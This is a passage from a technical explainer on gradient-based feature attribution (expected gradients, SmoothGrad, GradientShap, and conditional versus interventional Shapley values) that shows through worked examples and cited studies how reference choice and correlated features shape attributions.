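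Checking whether the ranking of features stays the same between runs can also miss errors. In controlled examples, *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) found that rankings can be stable even when the attribution values are inaccurate. The attributions (2, 1) in the hand example rank the features correctly but are twice as large as they should be, which the sum would reveal. As with SmoothGrad, the spread of the samples measures each feature's sampling error directly. *XU-RS* used expected gradients to find which words in a medical exam question influence a language model's uncertainty about its answer. For a model with 3 billion parameters, it drew 512 samples from 256 reference questions. For one with 7 billion, it averaged the results from three collections of 1,024 references, with 1,024 samples each.

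### One reference per training step

Erion and colleagues developed expected gradients for use during training, where they penal, ise attributions that lack some desired property, such as being similar for neighbouring pixels. Integrated gradients would make every training step far slower. With expected gradients, they needed only one reference per input for their image networks, which adds one gradient call.

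This works because training already takes many small, noisy steps, each based on a random batch of the data, and their errors partly cancel. The reference for each image can be another image from the same batch, so no extra data has to be loaded. Over one pass through the training set, every image serves as a reference, tens of thousands in total.

Sampling errors do not fully cancel over training steps when the penalty uses absolute values, as the one for neighbouring pixels does. They make the attributions of two neighbours differ by chance, which raises the average penalty even if the exact attributions are equal. The image networks still ended up with smoother attribution maps, so the approximation was good enough for that purpose. Erion and colleagues used more references for other tasks, with 10 in a model of how cancer cells respond to drugs and all 100 training patients in a model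 of survival. One reference would be far too few to explain a finished network, because there are no later training steps to average over.

### GradientExplainer and GradientShap

Two widely used libraries offer expected gradients under other names. The SHAP library calls its version GradientExplainer, and Captum calls its version GradientShap.

| | GradientExplainer (SHAP) | GradientShap (Captum) |
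|---|---|---|
| Samples by default | 200 | 5 |
| Setting for noise on the input | `local_smoothing`, default 0 | `stdevs`, default 0 |
| Optional information on accuracy | Variances | Gaps between attributions and change in score |

The default number of samples makes the largest difference. Captum uses 5 samples by default, which makes the sampling error more than six times as large as with 200, so a user who doesn't change the setting will often get a map that is largely noise.

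Captum's GradientShap computes plain expected gradients by default. Its documentation describes it as adding white noise to the input, and its code uses the library's SmoothGrad routine, but the noise has a standard deviation of 0 unless the user changes it. Achara and colleagues used GradientShap without added noise. Smoothing is also optional in SHAP, and the example notebook *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet (PyTorch)* recommends it for smoother attributions.

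With noise added to the input, each line runs from a reference to a noisy copy of the input. The attributions then add up to f_σ(x) minus the average reference prediction, where f_σ is the blurred model from the previous section. They are still complete, but for the blurred model's score rather than the original model's. If blurring lowers the score from 7 to 6, the total also falls by 1.

As a measure of accuracy, Captum returns a gap for each sample, which is the difference between the sum of the attributions from a single gradient and the whole change in score. In the hand example, drawing the reference (0, 0) and α = 0.1 gives attributions that add up to 0.4, although the score changes by 2. Individual gaps can therefore be large even when the final attribution is accurate, so their average is a better measure.

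Captum users can also switch off the multiplication by xᵢ − x′ᵢ with the `multiply_by_inputs` option. The result is the average gradient along the lines, which measures sensitivity. In the hand example it is (0.75, 1.25), so x₂ now ranks above x₁. An older version of Captum used zero as the only reference if the user supplied none, which brought back the blind spot for black pixels. Both libraries present the results as approximate SHAP values. Captum's documentation justifies this by assuming, among other things, that the features are independent.

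### The reference set as a choice of question

The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the reference set, so changing the set changes the difference they explain. As with integrated gradients, each set of attributions is correct relative to the references used to compute it.

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, show how much the choice of reference matters in climate science. They trained a network to estimate the global average temperature, with natural year-to-year fluctuations removed, from a map of one year's surface temperatures. For a simulated map of 2022, the network predicted 15.4°C. They explained this prediction relative to four references, using both integrated gradients and Deep SHAP. The two methods gave almost identical maps.

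| Reference map | Network's output | Difference to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | 15.4°C |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C |

With the zero reference, the explanation is about why the Earth is warmer than freezing, so the credit goes mainly to the region between 55° south and 55° north. With the 1850–1880 reference, it is about global warming, and the Himalayas, eastern Asia and the Southern Ocean stand out. The Arctic warmed strongly but gets little credit with this reference. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest this is because its temperatures vary too much from year to year to reliably indicate the global trend.

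A review by Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, describes each of these references as physically defensible but warns that an average state may never occur. Expected gradients avoid this problem at the start of each line, since a user can draw individual years from 1850 to 1880 instead of averaging them into one map, but the points further along the line are still blends of two years.

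For a classifier, the whole data set is a natural choice for explaining why an input scores higher than a typical case. References from a particular class give a more specific comparison. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses references from slides without tumours to explain why a network finds a tumour in a microscope slide. Random references worked less well, partly because some came from the input's class and so had the features that the explanation should highlight. *FRInGe* (2026) cites similar work in particle physics, where averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a zero reference.

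In the tissue example, the choice of reference changes which parts of the slide get credit, even though there are only two alternatives, tumour and no tumour. This casts doubt on Mamalakis and colleagues' view that a single, uninformative reference should be enough for classification because the classes already define the alternatives. An uninformative reference is also hard to define in terms of pixels. *FRInGe* instead defines it by the network's output, as the point where the predicted class probabilities are most evenly spread.

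The references can also resemble the input closely. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) uses a generative model to produce several healthy versions of a patient's data and averages over them. Features that are the same in the patient and in every healthy version get an attribution of zero, so the explanation concentrates on what differs. The explanation therefore depends on the generative model as well as on the network. If the generative model fails to remove a sign of disease, that sign also gets an attribution of zero.

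Some questions call for a single reference. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, consider how a bank can explain why its forecast of credit losses changed between two runs, such as the 2025 and 2026 stress tests. The reference has to be the earlier run, because averaging over many past runs would instead explain the difference from their average forecast. Mei and Lin add that the straight line between two runs may not make sense, for instance if the runs cover different loans.

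Preparing the references can change what the attributions measure without the user noticing. Achara and colleagues had to shorten or pad each reference question to the length of the original, and kept the original's settings for which positions the model ignores. The model's uncertainty about a prepared reference can therefore differ from its uncertainty about the same question in normal use. The attributions may still add up correctly, because the check on their sum also uses the prepared references.

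The size of the reference set and the number of samples are separate choices. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that SHAP explanations of deep networks became more stable with larger reference sets, but did not determine a best size. In the SHAP methods it considers, computing time grows in proportion to the size of the set. With expected gradients, the time depends on the number of samples. Drawing the same number of samples from 50,000 references requires no more gradient computations than drawing them from 50, so there is little reason to use a small set unless the question calls for one. Different reference data also define different target values, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out. If a user picks 20 references at random to represent a data set, drawing more samples from those 20 gives a more precise answer for the 20, but that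 answer can still be far from the one for the whole data set.

### Comparison with SmoothGrad

Expected gradients and SmoothGrad both average gradients at random points, but the results have different meanings.

| | SmoothGrad | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | Sensitivity | Contribution |
| Sampled points | Close to the input, depending on σ | On lines from the references to the input |
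| Sum of the entries | No fixed value | f(x) minus the average reference prediction |
| Result for a linear model | wᵢ | wᵢ × (xᵢ − average reference value) |
| Main choice for the user | Noise level | Reference set |

SmoothGrad and expected gradients can rank features in opposite orders. For f = x₁x₂ at (2, 1), SmoothGrad gives (1, 2) at any noise level, because a small change in x₂ has twice the effect of the same change in x₁. Expected gradients with the two references above give (1, 0.5), because x₁ is further from its reference values than x₂ is from its own. Their units also differ. A SmoothGrad entry is a change in score per unit of the feature, so measuring a patient's height in metres instead of centimetres multiplies the entry for height by 100. Expected gradients are in units of the score and do not change if the references are converted too.

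Higgs and colleagues measured how much sensitivities and contributions can differ. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model with three variables whose equations are known, and derived both quantities from the equations. With one exception, the sizes of a method's attributions had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with the derived values of the same kind, but only 0.19 to 0.33 with derived values of another kind. They tested raw gradients and integrated gradients, but the same distinction applies to the averaged methods, so a disagreement between a SmoothGrad map and an expected gradients map is not a sign that either is wrong.

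*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* links the two methods by using noisy copies of the input as the references for expected gradients. The resulting formula looks much like SmoothGrad multiplied by the input, but with x′ = x + ε, the multiplier x − x′ is −ε (the article omits the minus sign), which averages to zero. For a linear model, every feature then gets an attribution of zero, while SmoothGrad returns the weights. In general, these attributions add up to f(x) − f_σ(x), the score at x minus its average over the noisy copies. They reflect how the function curves around the input rather than its slope, which SmoothGrad measures.

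## Where independence is assumed, and when it matters

SmoothGrad and expected gradients don't require independent features. Both averages can be calculated however strongly the features are correlated, and the results are correct as averages because the blurring identity for SmoothGrad and the completeness of expected gradients still hold. The formulas for sampling error do assume independence, but between random samples rather than between features.

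Features are treated as independent in three places. SmoothGrad draws its noise separately for each feature. Expected gradients approximate SHAP values, as Lundberg and Lee defined them, if the features are independent and the model is roughly linear between each reference and the input. People also tend to read each entry of a map as the effect of changing one feature while the others stay the same.

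### Independent noise in SmoothGrad

Captum implements the noise in Smilkov and colleagues' formula by drawing a separate random number for each position in the input array, using the same standard deviation throughout. If a model takes several arrays, such as a scan and a list of blood values, the user can choose a noise level for each array. Captum has no setting for correlation between features.

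Two features with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99 illustrate the effect on correlated data. Their data points form a narrow ellipse along the diagonal. The variance is 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 along the long axis, which is the scaled sum (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 along the short axis, which is the scaled difference (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Isotropic noise has the same standard deviation in every direction, here σ = 0.2.

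| Direction | Standard deviation of the data | Standard deviation of the noise | Noise in data units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled sum | 1.41 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Scaled difference | 0.10 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The last column divides the noise by the spread of the data. Along the sum, the noise is barely noticeable. Along the difference, it typically moves the input by two standard deviations, to places where real data are rare. Squaring the distances in data units and adding them gives the squared Mahalanobis distance, εᵀΣ⁻¹ε, where ε is the noise. Its average is

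0.2² × (1/1.99 + 1/0.01) ≈ 4.02

For independent features with the same variances, the average is 0.2² × (1 + 1) = 0.08, about 50 times smaller. For two features with correlation ρ, the ratio of the correlated average to the independent one is 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 1.3 for a correlation of 0.5 and 5.3 for 0.9. This ratio doesn't depend on σ, so lowering the noise level brings the noisy copies closer to the data, but their squared distance is still about 50 times what it would be with independent features.

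A milder version occurs with the two neighbouring pixels from the first section, which each have a standard deviation of 50 grey levels and have a correlation of 0.95. Noise at 10% of the range, the lowest level usually recommended, is 0.37 standard deviations along their sum and 2.3 along their scaled difference. It hardly changes the pair's overall brightness but makes the two pixels differ much more than neighbours usually do.

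Whether this distorts the map depends on how the model behaves at such inputs. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so SmoothGrad returns its weights under any noise. A model with a bend just outside the data can give a very different result. Consider, with the same two features and means of zero,

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10 × ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.3)

The second term switches on when x₁ exceeds x₂ by more than 0.3, which happens for only 1.7% of real inputs. At (1, 1) the gradient is (1, 0), but with σ = 0.2, 14% of the noisy copies cross that threshold, and the exact SmoothGrad value is (2.44, −1.44). SmoothGrad thus shows x₂ as a strong negative influence, although a small change in x₂ has no effect for 98% of real inputs. If the features were independent, 42% of inputs would lie beyond the threshold, and a large entry for x₂ would reflect an effect that x₂ often has on the output.

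The SmoothGrad value is still a correct average of the model's gradients over the noisy copies. This is the average to use for studying how the model responds to a faulty sensor that adds independent noise. If the goal is to learn how the model responds to ordinary inputs, the noisy copies should resemble those inputs, and correlating the noise is one way to do that.

### Real references and the points between them

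Expected gradients samples whole, real inputs as references, so neighbouring pixels in a reference image are as similar as in any other photograph. But the method also computes gradients at points between a reference and the input being explained, and those points may be unrealistic.

When the data are Gaussian, as in the ellipse above, the points on a straight line between two plausible inputs are also plausible. All inputs within a given Mahalanobis distance of the centre form an ellipse, and a straight line between two points in an ellipse stays inside it. The midpoint of two independent random draws has covariance Σ/2, so its features have the same correlations as the data and 71% of the standard deviation.

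In the model with the bend, the gap between x₁ and x₂ shrinks steadily along each line to the input (1, 1), so very few points lie beyond the bend. Expected gradients give about (1.02, −0.03), while SmoothGrad gives (2.44, −1.44). Without the bend, both methods would give (1, 0) here, although they measure different quantities.

Correlation is also fairly harmless when the model is nearly linear. Erion and colleagues tested expected gradients on synthetic data with correlated features. The method scored higher than integrated gradients on 17 of 18 measures of whether an attribution finds the features that matter to a model. But the target was linear, so the result provides little evidence about models that are strongly nonlinear away from the data.

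An input can preserve the correlations between features and still be unrealistic, because many data sets are not shaped like a Gaussian cloud. Suppose the data form two tight clusters, with every feature close to 0 in one and close to 1 in the other. The features are then almost perfectly correlated. At the midpoint between the clusters, every feature is 0.5, which fits the correlation, but no real input is nearby. Similarly, the midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure.

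### Interventional and conditional expectations

The link between expected gradients and SHAP values depends on what it means for a feature to be absent. Lundberg and Lee used a conditional expectation. For a set S of present features, it averages the model's output over inputs that share the explained input's values for S:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The remaining features then take values that occur together with the fixed ones. An interventional expectation fixes the same features but draws the rest without regard to them:

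v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The interventional version copies the features in S from the explained input and the rest from a random reference. The features copied from the reference keep their correlations with each other but lose their correlations with the features in S. Some papers call the conditional version observational or on-manifold, and the interventional version marginal or off-manifold.

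For example, take the same two features as before, the input (1, 1), and the model f = x₁, which ignores x₂.

| Known features | Conditional expectation | Interventional expectation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.99 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ in one row. If x₂ is 1, x₁ is probably close to 1, so the conditional expectation of the output is 0.99. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. Under the conditional expectation, x₂ contributes 0.99 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, an average of 0.495. x₁ contributes 1 if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes second, an average of 0.505. Under the interventional expectation, the Shapley values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

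Expected gradients also give (1, 0), because the gradient is (1, 0) everywhere and the input's x₁ is on average 1 higher than the reference's. For a general correlation ρ, the conditional Shapley value of x₂ is ρ/2, so the gap shrinks as the correlation falls and disappears when the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey state more generally that the two expectations agree only for mutually independent features. The Shapley values based on them can still coincide by chance. For f = x₁ + x₂, both versions give (1, 1) at the input (1, 1), whatever the correlation.

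### The conditions in the software documentation

According to the *Algorithm Descriptions* page in its documentation, Captum's version of expected gradients approximates SHAP values if "the input features are independent" and "the explanation model is linear between the inputs and given baselines". The README for version 0.45 of the SHAP library gives the same two conditions. The reference page for SHAP's GradientExplainer gives neither, so a user who reads only that page will see the results described as approximate SHAP values with no caveat about correlated features.

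The second condition is also loosely worded. SHAP values are additive by design, so an "explanation model" built from them is always linear. An earlier SHAP README was clearer, since it required the model itself to be approximately linear between each reference and the input.

Feature independence makes the conditional and interventional expectations equal. Without it, expected gradients for a linear model still equal the interventional Shapley values exactly, as in the example above. So independence matters only to someone who wants SHAP values in the original, conditional sense.

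If a model is linear, its expected gradients equal its interventional Shapley values. If it is nonlinear, the two can differ even for a single reference, where correlation has no effect, as they did for the smaller of two numbers in the first section. Linearity is a stricter condition than necessary, because the two also agree for any sum of separate functions of each feature, even if those functions are nonlinear. An image network is neither linear nor a sum of this kind, and its inputs are strongly correlated, so the documentation gives no assurance that its expected gradients are close to SHAP values in either sense.

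Even where interventional Shapley values and expected gradients give the same attributions, they evaluate the model on different inputs. Interventional Shapley values use splices, which take some features from the explained input and the rest from a reference. If the input is (1, 1) and the reference is (−1, −1), the splices are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each lies 14 standard deviations from the centre of the data along the scaled difference. Expected gradients instead follow the straight line between the input and the reference, which passes through (0, 0). The criticism that interventional Shapley values use impossible inputs therefore applies less strongly to expected gradients.

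### The dispute over which expectation is right

Lundberg and Lee treated the interventional expectation as a convenient approximation. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that it is the correct definition and warn against attempts to "improve" it by accounting for correlation.

Janzing and colleagues base their argument on the difference between observing a value and setting it. Suppose a hidden common cause makes three features rise and fall together. Among inputs where x₁ is high, x₂ and x₃ are usually high too, so a high average output may be due to those two features. If someone sets x₁ to a high value and leaves the others alone, any change in the average output is due to x₁. This is always possible for a computer model because its inputs are just numbers passed to a program. Janzing and colleagues therefore don't need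 to know how the features influence one another in the world.

In the main example, the model is f = x₁ and its two binary features are always equal. At (1, 1), the prediction is ½ above average. Conditional Shapley values give each feature ¼, so x₂ gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

The experiments in the same paper provide less evidence for interventional values than they seem to. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took a feature's weight times its deviation from its average as the correct attribution. For a linear model, that formula is the interventional Shapley value, so the interventional values were almost certain to come closer to it, as they did in simulations and on movement data from smartphones. The simulations also used the most extreme correlation possible, with every feature a fixed multiple of the same random number.

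In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021) argue that v(S) should be the conditional expectation of the prediction given the features in S, because this is the guess with the smallest expected squared error when only those features are known. By this standard, Kernel SHAP, a widely used method that estimates Shapley values from splices, can be very misleading for correlated features even if the model is linear. Aas and colleagues extended Kernel SHAP to account for the missing features' dependence on the known ones when drawing them, and found that this gave more accurate Shapley values.

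They measured accuracy against the conditional values, so each side has shown that its method is better at computing its own target. In the example with f = x₁ and a correlation of 0.99, each side would count the other's answer as wrong by 0.495 for both features. A linear model responds to a change in the same way everywhere, so unrealistic inputs don't distort its attributions, and the two sides disagree only about what an attribution for such a model should mean.

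For nonlinear models, unrealistic inputs can be a problem by themselves. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) built a test whose correct answer comes from neither formula. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. An isolation forest, a detector made of random decision trees, found all the outliers.

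A correct explanation of an outlier should rank those five features highest. The interventional Shapley values failed to for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The conditional values erred much less often at every noise level. Frye and colleagues traced the errors to the splices, since combining features from two normal points often produced a point the detector treated as an outlier.

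The experiment is good evidence that splicing can give wrong explanations. The evidence is indirect for expected gradients, because the method uses blends instead of splices and cannot explain a detector whose output changes only in jumps. A blend of points from the two clusters is also unrealistic, but the experiment doesn't show what a differentiable detector would output for it.

Frye and colleagues' other main argument does apply to expected gradients. When features are strongly related, one can change a model so that it stops using a sensitive feature but makes the same predictions from the others. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The interventional Shapley value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional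 explanations of the two versions were similar.

The expected gradients method gives zero for a feature that the network does not use. Erion and colleagues list this as one of the method's guarantees, and it holds whether or not the features are correlated. If the feature is sex, a zero is the right answer for an engineer deciding whether to delete that column, but it could seriously mislead a regulator who wants to know whether the decisions still differ by sex.

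Conditional values can give credit to a feature that the model never used. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* with health records for 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the list of features to explain, it received credit and the other features' credit fell, even though the model had not changed. This can help reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for an excluded feature, but it also makes conditional attributions depend on which unused features the user lists.

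### Choosing by the question

Chen and colleagues argue that neither expectation is right in general. Interventional values are "true to the model" because they describe how a particular model uses its inputs, while conditional values are "true to the data" because they also reflect how the features are related in the world. The paper illustrates each with an application.

In the first, a bank's model has rejected a loan application, and the applicant wants to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on data from LendingClub, a lending website. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, changed as many as ten of them to their averages, one at a time, and measured the fall in the predicted log odds of default. The interventional ranking produced a much larger fall. As with Janzing and colleagues' experiments, this was to be expected,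 because the log odds are linear in the features and setting a feature to its average lowers them by exactly that feature's interventional Shapley value. The test does show that the interventional values answer the applicant's question about the model, but it assumes that an applicant can change one feature without affecting the others.

In the second application, a biologist uses a model only as a way to find genes that affect how leukaemia patients respond to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40, because these values also give credit to correlated genes that the model left out.

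An elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, recovered about as many genes with interventional values as the conditional calculation did. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. When the aim is to learn about the world, it may be more practical to change the model than the explanation method.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that interventional values suit sparse models and conditional values suit highly correlated inputs. In the gene experiment, however, conditional values worked better even though the Lasso model was sparse. The loan data show that the purpose of the explanation matters more than the type of model or data.

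Frye and colleagues show that if a model predicts the true probability of every label, the conditional expectation for a set of features is the probability of the label given those features alone. To check this, they used a survey of drug use to train 1,024 models, one for every combination of ten features, to predict whether a person had taken LSD. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature agreed closely with the conditional Shapley values of a single model trained on all ten. Conditional Shapley values therefore measure how informative each feature is, which may be very different from how much a particular model uses it.

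Neither version shows what would happen if a feature itself changed in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version, in which setting a feature also changes whatever that feature influences. This requires knowing which features cause which. For f = x₁ at (1, 1), the attributions depend on which feature influences the other, even though the correlation is 0.99 either way.

| Question | What the other features do | Attributions for f = x₁ |
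|---|---|---|
| How does the output change if someone replaces this input value? | Keep their usual distribution | (1, 0) |
| How much does this value tell us about the output? | Take values that occur together with it | (0.505, 0.495) |
| How would the output change if the feature changed in the world? | Respond if the feature influences them | (1, 0) if x₁ influences x₂; (0.505, 0.495) if x₂ influences x₁ |

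Expected gradients answer the first question exactly for a linear model and more loosely for other models. They are a poor choice for the second question because they give zero attribution to any feature the model ignores, however informative that feature is.

### Reading each score on its own

SmoothGrad entries also describe the effect of changing one input value at a time. They are true of the model however correlated the features are, but they become misleading when someone applies them to a change that would affect several features at once.

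For example, suppose the SmoothGrad entries for two neighbouring pixels are 0.03 and −0.02 per grey level. Brightening the first pixel alone by 10 grey levels would raise the blurred model's score by about 0.3. If the first pixel is brighter because more light falls on the scene, the second is likely to be brighter too, by 9.5 grey levels on average at a correlation of 0.95. The score then rises by only 0.3 − 0.19 = 0.11. Predicting the effect of more light requires adding up the effects of all the pixel changes. The model could also be using the second pixel as a suppressor variable, to cancel noise in the first, in which case the negative entry would not mean that brightness at the second pixel counts against the class.

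Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions describe causes only under assumptions about how the data arise, and studies rarely state these assumptions. This is compatible with Janzing and colleagues' causal argument, which concerns the numbers passed to a program. A score that would fall if the blood pressure input were lower might not fall if the patient's actual blood pressure were lower, because lower blood pressure would usually come with other changes.

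Some researchers think the one-at-a-time reading is justified for images. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) argue that pixels are independent in a causal sense, because covering a cat's ear doesn't change the pixels of its eye, and a photograph with an object in front of the cat is still a valid image. They accept that treating pixels as independent seems far-fetched, since a cat's ear usually has an eye near it.

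The argument works for covering parts of an image, which is how Chockler and colleagues' method finds explanations. It offers less support for SmoothGrad, which changes every pixel by a separate random amount, because placing an object in front of a cat doesn't change the image that way. It also doesn't cover changes in lighting or focus, which affect many pixels together. Chockler and colleagues limit their claim to images. For tables and spectra, they describe independence as an approximation that may lead to inaccurate results.

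## Recognising what correlation does: unstable credit and false positives

Correlated features can distort attributions in two ways that are hard to see in a single map. Credit can move from one feature to a near copy of it after retraining, and it can go to features that have no relation to the target. In both cases the explanation may describe the model correctly. Both effects come from what the model learned from correlated data, so averaging its gradients doesn't remove them. Researchers study these effects on synthetic data, where they know the correct attribution in advance.

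### Credit that moves between copies

Suppose two thermometers always agree, so that x₁ = x₂ in every training example, and the target is the temperature they show, measured from its average. A linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ then predicts perfectly whenever the weights add up to 1. For the input (2, 2) and references that average 0, three such models give:

| Weights | Prediction | SmoothGrad | Expected gradients |
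|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| (10, −9) | 2 | (10, −9) | (20, −18) |

Each row describes its own model accurately. The expected gradients add up to 2 every time, so all three pass the completeness check. For a linear model, SmoothGrad returns the weights whatever the noise, so adding noisy copies, changing σ or running it again would not change the result. The instability shows up only when someone retrains the model.

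With gradient descent, the split between the thermometers depends on the random starting weights. Since the thermometers' values are identical, the two weights receive the same update at every step, and the difference between them stays the same. Weights that start at (0.3, −0.1) end at (0.7, 0.3). The extreme solution (10, −9) would need a starting difference of 19, so ordinary training rarely produces it. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, shrinks the difference and leads to a nearly even split.

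With near copies, the data do contain some information about the split, but not much. Take two features with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and a target that includes noise with standard deviation s. If least squares fits the weights to n examples, the standard deviation of each weight from one training set to the next is about

s / √(n(1 − ρ²))

When ρ = 0.99, the standard deviation of each weight is seven times what it would be for independent features. With s = 1, it is 0.22 for 1,000 examples and 0.007 for a million. The sum of the two weights varies much less, with a standard deviation of 0.03 for 1,000 examples. The data therefore determine the pair's total credit much more precisely than how that credit is split between the two features.

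### Retrained networks on synthetic climate data

*The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in neural networks, using a benchmark adapted from *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes, 2021). Each input is a synthetic map showing how far sea surface temperature is from its seasonal average in each of 460 ocean cells. The maps are drawn from a normal distribution with correlations taken from real monthly observations. The target is the sum of 460 functions, one per cell, each made of straight segments with random slopes. Because the target is a sum, the correct attribution for a cell is the value of its own function.

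To strengthen the correlations, Krell and colleagues mixed the correlation matrix with a matrix J that consists entirely of ones:

Σ_new = (1 − w)Σ_old + wJ

They repeated this nine times, raising w from 0.1 to 0.9. By this formula, two cells that are uncorrelated in the real data reach a correlation of 0.94 at the sixth step and more than 0.999 at the ninth. For each of the nine matrices, they generated training sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million maps. On each set they trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed, for a total of 360.

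They explained the predictions with gradient × input and Kernel SHAP, and kept the raw gradient as a sanity check. They left out SmoothGrad because its results in the 2021 benchmark were so close to the raw gradient's. They then calculated, for 100 validation maps per network, how strongly each attribution map correlated with the correct one and with the other networks' maps.

With 1,000 training maps, stronger correlation did not reduce the average agreement with the correct attributions. Agreement increased at first, probably because smoother inputs made the task easier to learn. But it also became much more variable, with a sharp jump at the sixth matrix, so some attributions matched the truth closely and others poorly. With a million training maps, the networks recovered the true function and their attributions agreed at every level of correlation. This is consistent with the least-squares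 formula, in which a large enough n makes up for a small 1 − ρ².

The more closely the networks' attributions agreed with one another, the more closely they tended to match the correct attributions, in a roughly linear relationship. This is useful because anyone who can retrain a model can measure agreement between networks without knowing the correct attributions. Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, though, because weight decay would make every thermometer model split the credit evenly between the two thermometers, even if the target physically depended on only one of them.

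Krell and colleagues conclude that the variation came mostly from the networks, which had learned different functions, and not from errors in the attribution methods. When they replaced some of the cells, the attributions predicted the change in a network's output about as well at high correlation as at low. For square patches of cells, adding up the SHAP values of the single cells also gave almost the same result as treating the whole patch as one feature. They would not expect this match if correlation within the patch were distorting the values.

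The patch comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. When a model is additive, meaning that each feature contributes separately to its output, the SHAP value of a patch equals the sum of its cells' values, however correlated the cells are. These networks had learned to approximate an additive function, and Krell and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on this. In earlier work on FogNet, a network that forecasts coastal fog, Krell and others found large differences between attributions at different scales.

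The patches helped to locate the disagreement. SHAP attributions matched the truth much better for patches of 2 by 2 cells than for single cells, and the improvement tended to be larger when the data were more strongly correlated. Agreement between networks improved similarly. The networks had apparently credited different cells within the same small neighbourhood, just as the thermometer models give different attributions that always sum to 2. If two networks' attributions differ on single cells but agree on small patches, credit has probably moved between neighbours, whereas if they also differ on patches, the networks may rely on different regions. Very large patches are less informative, because the 18 by 32 grid holds only about a dozen patches of 8 by 8 cells.

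### Differences between networks that survive smoothing

Retrained image networks also disagree, and SmoothGrad does little about it. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of each network with different random seeds. For every image they divided the size of the average map by the size of its pixel-by-pixel standard deviation across the 30 networks. A ratio below 1 means that the differences between the networks outweigh what their maps have in common. Thirty completely unrelated maps would still score about 0.18, because their average would not be exactly zero. The ratios for Imagenette photographs were:

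| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |

The last row should be compared with the row above it, and the added noise brought no improvement there. On CIFAR-10, the noise helped somewhat, raising the ratio from 0.742 to 0.789 for ResNet18 and from 0.744 to 0.878 for ResNet101. Small differences in these figures are weak evidence because the SmoothGrad results come from only 50 images per data set.

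A ratio of 0.68 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.3 between the maps of two networks, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The ResNet18 networks all had validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%, so one could not tell from accuracy how much their maps differed.

Woerl and colleagues did not vary the correlation between pixels, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the disagreement that correlation causes. Nonlinearity clearly contributes. In small networks trained on pictures of clothing, the ratio dropped sharply when they added ReLUs or max-pooling. The random order of the training images also matters, since giving every ResNet18 the same initial weights raised the ratio only from 0.694 to 0.830.

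Even the simplest linear networks still disagreed somewhat, which Woerl and colleagues attributed to imperfect optimisation. Correlated pixels would make optimisation imperfect in this way. With a correlation of 0.99, gradient descent on a squared error corrects a mistake in the difference between two weights about 200 times more slowly than a mistake in their sum, so part of the random starting difference remains when training stops. Low agreement between retrained networks is a reason to suspect correlation, but other causes are possible.

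### A feature that cancels a disturbance

A suppressor variable leads to a different kind of misreading. Let s be the signal to predict and d a disturbance, independent of each other, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The model receives

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

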